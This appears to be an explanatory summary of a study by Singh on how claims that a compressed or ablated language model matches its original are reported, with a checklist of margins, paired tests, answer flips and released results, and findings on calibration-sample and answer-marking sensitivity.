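Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had a margin stated in advance or question-by-question results released for the tasks in the claim. Five included too little information to assess numerically. Ten of the other 11 were based on enough questions for a 2-point margin, so the evidence was often large enough, but readers could not check it.

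Singh proposes that every such claim should state a margin, give the result of a paired test, report flips beside the change in accuracy, compare the number of questions with the number needed, and release the individual results. For an ablation, a paper should include:

- the exact edit, what replaced the removed part, and the text used to choose that part;
- the margin for each test, with a record that it came before the results;
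- the number of answers lost and gained on each test, with the interval;
- the same numbers for a second run of the intact model;
- the guessing score, the sampling settings and the number of tries per question;
- the result of every random removal, not only their average;
- the tests that the model failed and those that settled nothing;
- both models' answers to every question, and the program that marked them.

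The result of an ablation can depend on which sample of text was used to choose the part to remove. Singh compared two compression methods on eight combinations of model and benchmark, calibrating them on five random samples of text from the same collection. In five of the eight, the choice of sample changed which method scored higher.

The marking program can matter even more. In a small exploratory test, Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in one model's GSM8K solutions, and the score for the same solutions rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.
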